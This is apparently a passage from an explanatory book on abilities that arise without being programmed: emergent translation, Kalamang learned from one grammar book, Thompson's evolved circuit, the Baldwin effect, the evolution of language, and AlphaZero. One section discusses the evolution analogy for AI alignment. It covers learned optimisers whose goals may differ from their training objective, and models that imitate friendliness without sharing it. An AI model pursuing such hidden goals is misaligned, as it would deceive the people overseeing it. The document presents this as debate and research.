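These experiments don't show how much PaLM's Bengali depended on the 43,046 pairs. For the group of 29 less common languages that includes Bengali, the larger test model scored 6.6 when translating into English with five examples, and 5.0 when trained without the pairs. The full PaLM, which was far bigger and had trained on much more text, averaged 35.4 for the same group. Nobody has retrained a model of that size without the pairs.

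Shao and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the experiment. They trained models with 1.35 billion weights on equal amounts of English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). In some training sets, they deleted every document they could find that contained both languages, about 2% of the total. In others, they then put some of these documents back.

| Training text | English to French (BLEU) | French to English (BLEU) |
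|---|---|---|
| All documents | 25.4 | 28.6 |
| No bilingual documents | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| Only translations put back | 22.7 | 28.8 |
| Only mixed-language documents put back | 17.4 | 18.7 |

The translations accounted for most of the bilingual documents' effect on translation ability, although they were only about a seventh of those documents, or roughly 0.3% of all the text. Many came from university theses with abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and travel sites. Documents that mixed languages without translating were five times as common but helped much less, and they made almost no difference for German.

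The models trained without bilingual documents did nearly as well as those trained with them on tests of reasoning and understanding in more than one language. Their translations often kept the general meaning but lost details. One model translated "The students should receive a grant immediately" into German without "immediately", and turned a man's "kids" into his "Familie". Shao and colleagues conclude that a model can match the meanings of whole sentences across languages without any translations, but needs translated text to match individual words. Models may be able to match meanings without translations because people write about similar things in every language, so words like "dog" and "chien" appear in similar surroundings.

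So PaLM could learn to translate without anyone at Google intending it to, or even knowing that its training data contained translations. The designers collected text from the web, which included worked examples from people who had written bilingual abstracts and rental listings. It is clearer that the designers didn't foresee PaLM's ability to translate than that this ability went beyond what the examples taught.

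Developers can also deliberately add translations to the training data. In *OpenSeal* (2026), researchers further trained a model on English sentences paired with their translations into Southeast Asian languages. When they replaced the translations with unrelated text in the same languages, the model's score for translating into English fell from 38.04 to 23.19. The timing also matters. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that a model given all its translated text at the start of training could translate at first, but lost the ability completely after the translations ran out. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026), researchers paired whole documents with their translations, and their models did best when they trained on these pairs first and on ordinary text afterwards. A designer who adds translations has specified translation through examples, although the model's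 objective is still to predict the next word.

### A language from a book

According to BuzzFeed News, Mitchell also tweeted that an AI system can't speak well-formed languages it has "never had access to". But a user can give a system access to a language without training it, by putting a description of the language in the prompt.

Machine Translation from One Book, published by Garrett Tanzer and colleagues in 2024, tests this with Kalamang, a Papuan language with almost no presence on the internet. A model receives a 500-page grammar, a word list and several hundred translated sentences, and then has to translate new sentences. Google promoted this ability when it launched Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in very long prompts, as Slator reported in *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*. The model seemed to have learned from the grammar book much as a linguist would.

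In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested this interpretation by dividing the book in two. One part held its example sentences and word pairs with their translations, and the other held the grammar explanations, which were more than four times as long. They gave different combinations to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family, and scored the results with chrF++. Its scores also range from 0 to 100, but they aren't comparable with BLEU scores because chrF++ counts matching sequences of letters as well as words.

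| What the prompt contained | English to Kalamang (chrF++) | Kalamang to English (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, a word list and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The scores in the first row are lower than the 18 or 19 that a crude program got by looking up each word in a dictionary, so the model knew little or no Kalamang beforehand. The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translating into Kalamang, but most of this gap disappeared when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly and labelled the meaning or function of each part of a word.

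By themselves, the explanations roughly doubled the scores. Aycock and colleagues think this is because the explanations mention many Kalamang words. Across all their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations gave no significant benefit beyond that.

Examples can also teach grammar without stating it. In the book's sentence about a dog that ate a fish, the word for fish is "sor=at". In another Kalamang sentence, "mu pas sem=ten=at koup", which means "They hugged the scared woman", the phrase for the woman also ends in "=at". A reader who compares the two may guess that "=at" marks the person or thing the action affects. The grammar book states this rule, but a translator can use the pattern without having read the rule.

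The researchers then trained a small translation model, with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's sentence pairs, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English. This suggests that the success on this test came less from reading a grammar than from having enough translated sentences. The small model had already been trained to translate many other languages, though, so the result doesn't show that 1,200 sentences are enough to learn Kalamang from scratch.

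Two other languages gave similar results. Gemini had already trained on some Guarani, a language of Paraguay, and scored 26.6 translating into it with no help. Its score fell to 22.2 with a grammar book in the prompt and to 25.8 with only the book's examples. For Nepali, the book made little difference.

Gemini could make some use of grammar on questions about grammar. Aycock and colleagues asked it to label the parts of Kalamang words, such as "fish" and "object" for the two parts of "sor=at". It labelled 40.1% correctly with the whole book and 45.4% with only the examples. When they added a short list of facts about the language, such as its usual word order, the figure rose to 46.1%. A long textbook written for linguists may be a poor format for a model.

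The test has weaknesses. It originally had only 50 short, fairly easy sentences in each direction, which Aycock and colleagues combined into one set of 100. In Google's evaluation, the person who rated the translations did not speak Kalamang fluently and was also rating their own attempts. The risk that newer models have trained on the grammar book is also growing, since *SIEVE* (2026) describes it as essentially the only Kalamang resource on the internet. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) avoided this problem for Kanuri, a West African language, by scanning a 1981 grammar that nobody had digitised.

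Aycock and colleagues' conclusion is about models from 2024, which mostly answered without reasoning first. Later researchers have looked for ways to get more from the explanations, such as turning them into examples. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), a language model uses a real sentence and some rules from the grammar book to write new sentences. From the sentence about the scared woman, it produced "They hugged the not-good woman" by changing the adjective. A translation system can then be trained on these sentences.

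Another approach is to train the model to use reference material. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) gives a model dictionary entries, similar sentences and passages from a grammar, asks it to work out a translation step by step, and uses reinforcement learning to reward good translations. The designers of such a system teach it how to translate a language it has never trained on, though they still don't teach it Kalamang itself.

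## Natural selection as a programmer: evolved circuits and the human capacity for language

Every language model learns from text by people who already had a language, but the first speakers had no such text to learn from. Their brains evolved by natural selection, without a designer to write instructions, pick examples or aim for a particular result. Human language is therefore the most extreme example of a capability that nobody programmed, and many arguments about where AI training will lead start from it.

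### Variation, a test and copying

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the minimum conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that some cases meet these conditions only weakly. For example, the most infectious computer viruses spread furthest but often don't mutate.

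A small advantage is enough to spread a gene variant through a population if it lasts. Suppose carriers of a variant leave 1% more offspring than everyone else. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1% per generation, and the variant goes from 0.1% of the population to 99.9% in about 1,400 generations. For humans, at 25 years per generation, that is about 35,000 years.

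Selection works even if nobody knows why a variant helps. It needs only a test, and an engineer can choose one other than survival and have a computer do the copying.

### Thompson's circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial selection to make a chip tell two tones apart. The chip was a *field-programmable gate array*, a grid of small components, or cells, that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. He used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours or pass them on. A string of 1,800 bits set what every cell did, allowing about 10⁵⁴² configurations.

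The circuit had to give one steady voltage for a tone of 1,000 cycles per second and another for a tone of 10,000. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responds within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought 100 such cells could not tell the tones apart.

The procedure was simple:

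1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged. To make the other 49 strings of the next generation, it picked parents, favouring those with higher scores, usually spliced two of them together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.
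4. It went back to the second step with the new strings, and continued for 5,000 generations.

This took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A steady 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for the low tone, still a copy of the input for the high tone |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for the low tone and mostly low for the high tone, with very odd waveforms |
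| 2,800 | Correct except for rapid glitches during the high tone |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

Thompson designed none of the wiring, but he had to design the test carefully. Earlier attempts failed because the test checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. He also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that simply passed its input through would get zero. Otherwise, such circuits scored slightly better than most others, and selection never produced anything better.

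To find out which cells mattered, he then used a program that fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant value, one after another, and released a cell if the circuit got worse. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing the value of one cell made the circuit perform much worse even though that cell did not send its own result anywhere, though two other signals passed through it.

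Each logic gate in a digital circuit is a group of transistors whose voltage can take any value between the levels that represent 0 and 1. Digital designers follow rules that keep the voltages at those two levels, but Thompson's procedure did not enforce those rules. He suggested that the unconnected cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, which could not happen if every signal were either 0 or 1 and travelled only along wires. Later analysis found that these cells lie beside, or on, the paths of signals whose timing is critical.

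The same analysis did not explain the central mechanism. The whole circuit is static while the input is high, but within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output depends on how long the pulse lasted. A computer simulation of the circuit didn't reproduce this, and neither did a copy made from separate chips. The best guess was that an unidentified part of the chip slowly stores or loses charge during the pulse.

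The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the laboratory had covered during the experiment, but when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output flickered for one of the tones. When he moved the configuration to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, and performance also got worse on another chip of the same model. Another 100 generations in the new position restored a perfect score, so selection could repair the circuit easily, but only for the conditions in which it was tested.

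Of the four standards (instructions, skill, intentions and foresight), the circuit did well on the first two. Thompson specified none of its connections. He argued that a person could not have designed it on paper, because that would require equations for every piece of metal and silicon on the chip. He allowed that a genius might prove him wrong about how compact a human design could be. On intentions, the circuit did what the score measured, but a useful tone detector would also need to work in cold weather. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

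### From genome to brain

Thompson's string contained a setting for every part of every cell. The human genome can't work like this. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so takes 2 bits to record, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with more than a thousand connections, or synapses, so it has at least 100 trillion synapses in all. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculates how much information a full list of these connections would take. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Zador says this exceeds the genome's capacity by a factor of a million or more. At 2 bits per base pair, his figures give a factor of about 600,000, not counting the bits needed to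 record the strength of each connection.

A very small animal doesn't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Nine bits can identify any one of 302 neurons, so a list of all the worm's connections would fit in about 8 kilobytes. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

Zador infers that in larger brains, genes specify rules for wiring and machinery for learning. A single rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size. Such rules can also leave the details to experience. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain become active when the rat enters a particular place. These cells start working the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the pup is born with a tendency to form a map, whose contents depend on where it goes.

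Genes do carry some specific knowledge. Zador's main argument is that most animal behaviour is not learned. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig.

The calculation also doesn't refute Chomsky's view that children are born with knowledge of grammar. A thousand-page grammar book contains only about 3 megabytes of text. Genes can't hold a list of synapses, but they might hold a few principles of grammar, if development can turn those principles into wiring. We can't tell whether it does by counting bits. Zador says only that inborn circuits may provide a scaffold that helps children learn their language quickly.

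### How learning can guide selection

If genes leave much of the brain's wiring to experience, most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. In 1896 James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan each suggested that learning could still steer evolution, without any learned skill passing into the genes. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) tested this idea, now called the *Baldwin effect*, with a deliberately extreme simulation.

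Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and only one combination of them is useful. A gene controls each connection and comes in three forms. A 1 means the connection is present, a 0 means it is absent, and a ? leaves it to a switch that the organism can set during its life. The organism learns by trying random switch settings. If it finds the useful combination, it stops searching and keeps those settings.

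In the simulation, selection without learning never solved the problem. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favor partial solutions. Even if an organism were born with all 20 correct, mating with an ordinary partner would usually break up the combination.

Learning changes this because it gives partly correct genes some value. Suppose an organism has time for 1,000 tries and every connection its genes fix is correct.

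| Connections left to learning | Average tries needed | Chance of success within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | Nearly 100% |
| 0 | None | Correct from birth |

An organism with more correct genes is more likely to find the answer and so to have offspring. The offspring inherit those genes but not the switch settings. Correct genes therefore spread, and Hinton and Nowlan's population found the answer after far fewer than a million organisms. In a later commentary, Conor Houghton of the University of Bristol likewise writes that learning makes part of a set of genes useful when the set would otherwise be useless until it was complete.

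Selection left many of the ?s in place. An organism with five connections left to learn needs only about 32 tries, so fixing those five in its genes brings almost no advantage. Selection can therefore leave some things to learning even when the right answer never changes.

Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that their simulation has limits. Each simulated gene controls one connection, which isn't how real genes work. The Baldwin effect also matters only where selection would struggle without it, and biologists disagree about how common such cases are. The organism must also be able to recognise the useful combination when it finds it. This ability gives learning its goal, so it has to evolve before learning can help selection.

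### Three accounts of the language faculty

Language leaves no fossils, and researchers disagree about what natural selection contributed to it. In 1990 Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued that language is a biological adaptation like the eye. They reasoned that it has many specialised parts that together turn a structured thought into a string of sounds, and that natural selection is the only known process that produces complex organs so well suited to a function.

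One objection was that the first person with a new gene for grammar would have had nobody to talk to. Pinker and Bloom replied that relatives might share the gene, and that other people could work out the meaning with some effort, so anyone who could understand it automatically would have an advantage. They also used Hinton and Nowlan's simulation to explain why selection would leave part of language to be learned, since there is little to gain from making that part inborn once children learn it reliably.

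In 2002, Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch gave selection for communication a much smaller role. They separated the many abilities that language uses, such as hearing, memory and control of the voice, from the part unique to humans and to language. They proposed that this part might be only *recursion*, the ability to put a phrase inside another of the same kind, as in "Ann thinks that Bob knows that it is raining". Recursion might even have evolved for another purpose, such as navigation or counting. Pinker and Ray Jackendoff objected in 2005 that words and speech sounds also have features that are found only in human language and that recursion doesn't explain.

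Zador's comments on the brain are consistent with the idea that little had to change for language to evolve. He notes that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and that nobody has found a basic principle in the human brain that is missing from a mouse's. But a few genetic changes could have affected many parts of language, so we can't tell from this whether recursion was the only new part.

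In 2008, Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater reversed the usual explanation by arguing that languages adapted to the brain far more than the brain adapted to language. Children pass on only what they manage to learn, so forms that are hard to learn or use tend to die out. After many generations, children guess the right rules because earlier children made the same guesses. This would answer the argument from the poverty of the stimulus without an inborn grammar.

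Christiansen and Chater also thought that genes for particular grammatical conventions could hardly have evolved. Languages can change greatly in a thousand years, while a gene variant with a 1% advantage takes tens of thousands of years to spread. Separated populations would also have adapted genetically to their own languages, yet a child from any population can learn any language. These arguments are good against genes for arbitrary conventions but weaker against genes for something every language needs, such as a way to show who did what to whom, because that need would have stayed the same long enough for selection to favor such genes.

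Language models lend some support to Christiansen and Chater's account, because the models learn much of grammar without any biological adaptation for it, though they learn from far more language than a child needs. On this account, the nearest thing grammar has to a programmer is the generations of people who spoke it, hardly any of whom meant to change it.

### Selection and gradient descent compared

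Training a neural network resembles natural selection in one basic way. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes both gradient descent and natural selection as blindly adjusting inner parameters to produce some outward behaviour. Neither process requires anyone to understand how the result works, though the two differ considerably in other respects.

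| | Natural selection | Thompson's experiment | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which guide how a brain grows | The settings of the chip | The network's weights |
| Feedback in each step | How many offspring each individual leaves | One score for each circuit | A slope for every weight |
| What carries over | Genes and, in humans especially, culture | The strings of settings | All the weights |
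| Who intends the result | Nobody | Thompson, through the score | The designers, through the objective and the data |

Evolutionary search uses far less feedback than gradient descent. Thompson's computer received one score per circuit, with no indication of which of the 1,800 bits to change. For a network with *n* weights, a small random step that happens to help gives, on average, about √(2/(π*n*)) of the improvement from a gradient-descent step of the same length. With a billion weights, that is about one forty-thousandth.

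Selection can make up for some of this with a large population. If mutations are tiny and the population varies in every direction, the average of the survivors moves roughly as it would under gradient descent. But gradient descent has no population and no offspring, so it isn't natural selection by Lewontin's conditions. Its greater speed also doesn't make the objective a better proxy for what the designers want.

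Evolution and gradient descent also differ in how they pass on what was learned. Hinton and Nowlan point out that it would be very hard to write what an animal has learned back into its genes, even if biology allowed it. That would require working backwards from the changed brain to genes that would grow one like it. Gradient descent avoids this because it changes the weights directly. A network can therefore keep millions of specific facts from one training step to the next, while a newborn inherits only what passes through the genome.

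When a developer trains a new model from scratch, they reuse code, data and their own experience, but the new model doesn't inherit what the old one learned.

### What evolution produced, and what training might

Many people use evolution to argue about the aims of future AI systems. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the comparison an influential technical form in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through options for one that scores well by an objective of its own. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and it could produce a network that is also an optimiser. The network's objective would have to agree with the designers' objective only during training, and could differ from it elsewhere.

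Hubinger and colleagues' main example of a system that acquires its own goals is the human being. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and it produced brains that plan ahead to get food, comfort, friendship and many other things. Among our ancestors, pursuing these things led to children often enough for such brains to spread. Hubinger and colleagues presented it as a possibility needing research that AI training could likewise produce systems that plan towards goals other than the one they were selected for.

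Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion. *Selective Breeding as an Alternate Analogy for Gradient Descent*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes the comparison with evolution as their primary argument that methods based on gradient descent will fail at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. The argument is that evolution selected people for reproduction alone, yet they are happy to use condoms, so training an AI to be helpful may also give it aims only loosely connected with helpfulness. In a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to pass through a stage with many shallow drives, a little like a squirrel's instincts, and to keep a messy set of goals from it.

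This example shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Ordinary training has also gone well in many cases. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about this dispute, the character Simplicia objects that people constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for.

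Some critics dispute even the claim that evolution failed with humans. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success in evolutionary terms because it increased the population so much. It adds that if intelligent species commonly stopped reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier ones. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, because a species that died out before it built anything would leave none. The size of the population also doesn't show that people want to maximise it, and an AI's designers would care about what the AI wanted as well as its results so far.

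*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* makes a better objection. Evolution selected people for particular traits, such as enjoying sex, rather than for a general aim of having descendants, and people still have those traits. If the comparison holds, AI systems should do the things that training selected them to do. But then the problem becomes choosing what to reward. Thompson's circuit did what he had selected it to do in the conditions where he had selected it, but the warm and cold tests still gave him a result he didn't want.

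### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope thinks most of these arguments compare AI training with the wrong process. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduces him as a leading researcher in *shard theory*, which focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. He criticizes the prediction of a *sharp left turn*, a moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods for keeping it aligned stop working. People who expect this often point to how quickly human abilities outpaced evolution.

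In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) explains humans' sudden leap in capability by comparing how fast brains and evolution learn. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly everything individuals learned was lost when they died. Human culture then let people pass some of their learning on. Even if only one ten-thousandth of it survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

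Developers put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the resulting weights, so they don't throw away learning on this scale. Pope writes that they could repeat the human leap in the same way only if they built a second learner inside their system with an objective that didn't include the developers' own, gave it billions of times more computation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks this would be a foolish way to build AI even for someone who cared only about its abilities.

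Pope also rejects the condom example as a case of a system that behaved well in training and then misbehaved in a new environment. People today learned what they want in a world that already had condoms, not on the savannah. In his terms, ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs with different data.

He is right about what people learn, but each generation inherits the brain's reward system. A child today enjoys sugar because selection shaped that reward when sugar was scarce. The old reward now operates in a new environment, and learning there doesn't necessarily correct it. AI designers, by contrast, choose the reward themselves and can change it when they notice a problem.

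Comparing training with a human lifetime supports one practical conclusion, that experience matters a great deal. Pope expects a model's values to depend much more on its training data than on details of its architecture. He also thinks that rewarding an action in one situation mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. That gives designers considerable influence, but it doesn't guarantee good results, since people can learn to gamble compulsively within a lifetime. In a footnote to the same post, Pope says he doesn't find lifetime learning especially informative either, but thinks it is a much better comparison than evolution.

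His critics dispute both his evolutionary history and his reasoning. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of the history misleading. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, for instance, so passing on knowledge isn't unique to humans, though humans pass on far more of it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to his claim that evolution becomes irrelevant once we understand its mechanism and find that it doesn't apply to AI. It argues that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases.

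Both objections have some force, but neither restores the original argument. A past case with a different mechanism can still be informative, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on the difference. Pope's arithmetic weakens the prediction of a *sudden* leap, because that prediction depends on how much learning is lost at death. It has much less effect on the claim that a selected system may pursue something other than what it was selected for, which doesn't depend on that loss.

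Pope still thinks that AI could improve very quickly if it took over AI research or gathered its own training data. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise future systems. A system that learns on its own for years would be more like a human and less like a model in a single supervised training run.

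### Pretraining as crude evolution

In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Andrej Karpathy described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, because it gives a network the starting point that an animal has at birth. Zador had similarly described evolution in 2019 as an outer loop that runs over generations and learning as an inner loop that runs over one life, and wrote that training a neural network has to do the work of both.

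This comparison supports a limited claim about data. A colt can walk within hours because it inherits most of that ability from evolution, so comparing all of a model's training with the colt's few hours of practice is unfair. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro made a similar point about language models and children. A trained model picking up a pattern from examples in a prompt is therefore a closer counterpart to a young animal learning.

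According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel pointed out that evolution has to compress everything into the genome, while pretraining has no such limit and puts knowledge straight into the weights. Evolution therefore comes closer to finding a way to learn than to storing knowledge. Patel put the genome at 3 gigabytes, but that allows a full byte for each base pair, which needs only two bits.

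Karpathy also stressed that brains came from a very different process. In a passage quoted by Willison, he says "we're not building animals" but "ghosts or spirits", because the models are trained by imitating what people have put on the internet. Evolution had no finished human to copy, whereas pretraining has billions of sentences in which people express what they want and care about. This makes it easier for a model to acquire human-like behaviour than the comparison with evolution would suggest.

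Yudkowsky and Soares reply that imitating a behaviour doesn't require sharing its causes. Someone sober can predict what a drunk person will say, and an AI could predict friendly behaviour without being friendly. Fluent imitation is therefore poor evidence of a model's aims, but this doesn't mean the aims are bad.

They also say that AI developers act like natural selection rather than like an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. A comment published with the *Response* to Pope rejects this version of the comparison too, because programmers' reasons for their choices have almost nothing in common with the causes of evolution. *Selective Breeding as an Alternate Analogy* suggests a middle course, in which training a model for a task is more like breeding animals. Breeders choose the traits they want and often get them, sometimes with unwanted side effects such as the breathing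 problems of flat-faced dogs.

Breeding is a closer analogy to AI training than natural selection is, and Thompson's experiment is closer still. He changed his scoring method when it failed, took the finished circuit apart to study it, and could have retrained it for a colder room. Natural selection has no designer who can do these things deliberately. But Thompson first had to find out that temperature mattered, and the score he had chosen did not show this.

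## AlphaZero and other systems that outperform their teachers

Board-game programs have surpassed the best human players, some without learning from any human games. These programs are relevant to language models, which learn in pretraining to predict what people wrote, so one might expect them to become no better than those people at anything.

### Learning from the rules alone

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its designers had first trained it on millions of moves by human experts. A year later David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It started with random moves, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Discover's *The AI That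 Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and overtook its predecessor after 36 hours.

Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

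AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both outputs are worthless at first, and the program improves them in a loop:

1. Before each move, it searches. It follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network considers probable, that have turned out well so far, or that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and the program averages that estimate into its score for every move along the way. It repeats this 800 times.
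2. It picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one.
3. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide who has won.
4. Gradient descent moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The program then plays more games with the new weights.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and estimates the result at 0.2. The search finds that A loses a piece a few moves later. Of its 800 lines, 200 begin with A, 560 with B and 40 with C, which makes its probabilities 25%, 70% and 5%. The program plays B and eventually wins. The objective for this position, where lower is better, is

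L = (z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + π₃ log p₃) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result, v is the network's estimate, the p's are the network's probabilities and the π's are the search's. The last term penalises large weights, much like the weight decay in the modular addition network. Without that term, L is 0.64 + 1.09 = 1.73. It would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities had matched the search's and its estimate had been 1. After enough training, the network suggests moves like B straight away, and the next search starts from better suggestions.

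AlphaZero's search relies on the network it is correcting, a circularity that Samuel's checkers program also had. The result of each game keeps AlphaZero's training tied to the real game, because only the rules determine who won.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules, a network whose layout matches the grid of the board, a limit on game length, and the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much randomness the program adds to its search. They did not give it any openings, piece values or list of useful features.

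| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |
| Games won, drawn and lost, out of 100 | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The training times sound short because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games. One such chip would have needed about five years for the chess games alone. A person who played ten games a day would need about 240 lifetimes, each with fifty years of play, to reach 44 million games.

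AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program with an evaluation formula that people had refined by hand, even though AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Critics complained that the fixed time of one minute per move and a small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish. In 2018 DeepMind reported a longer, 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero again won far more games than it lost.

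The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

AlphaZero's designers could not have written down how it judges a position, but much of what it learned was familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although it never trained on a human game. Silver and colleagues also found that it discovered and often played each of the twelve most popular human openings during training. The rules of chess evidently make some ideas useful to any strong player.

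Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity, or a weighted combination of its artificial neurons. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best with worse lines from the same search, and searched by computer for a simple direction that was stronger all along the best line.

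This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless. The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished one in positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts could be reconstructed at least as well from the positions in grandmasters' games as from those in AlphaZero's own.

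Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each worked through puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved a set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved a new set. The researchers had no names for the concepts and did not explain them to the grandmasters.

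| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to e3. This apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

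The result is promising but uncertain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for results this mixed. The gain is probably still more than luck, but its cause is unclear because no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Answers were also marked correct if they matched what AlphaZero would play, so the study shows that the grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero more often, but not that they became stronger players.

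Even so, the grandmasters, who are hard to surprise at chess, called some of the ideas new and "not natural". If AlphaZero did find ideas that the best players had missed, no designer could have programmed them.

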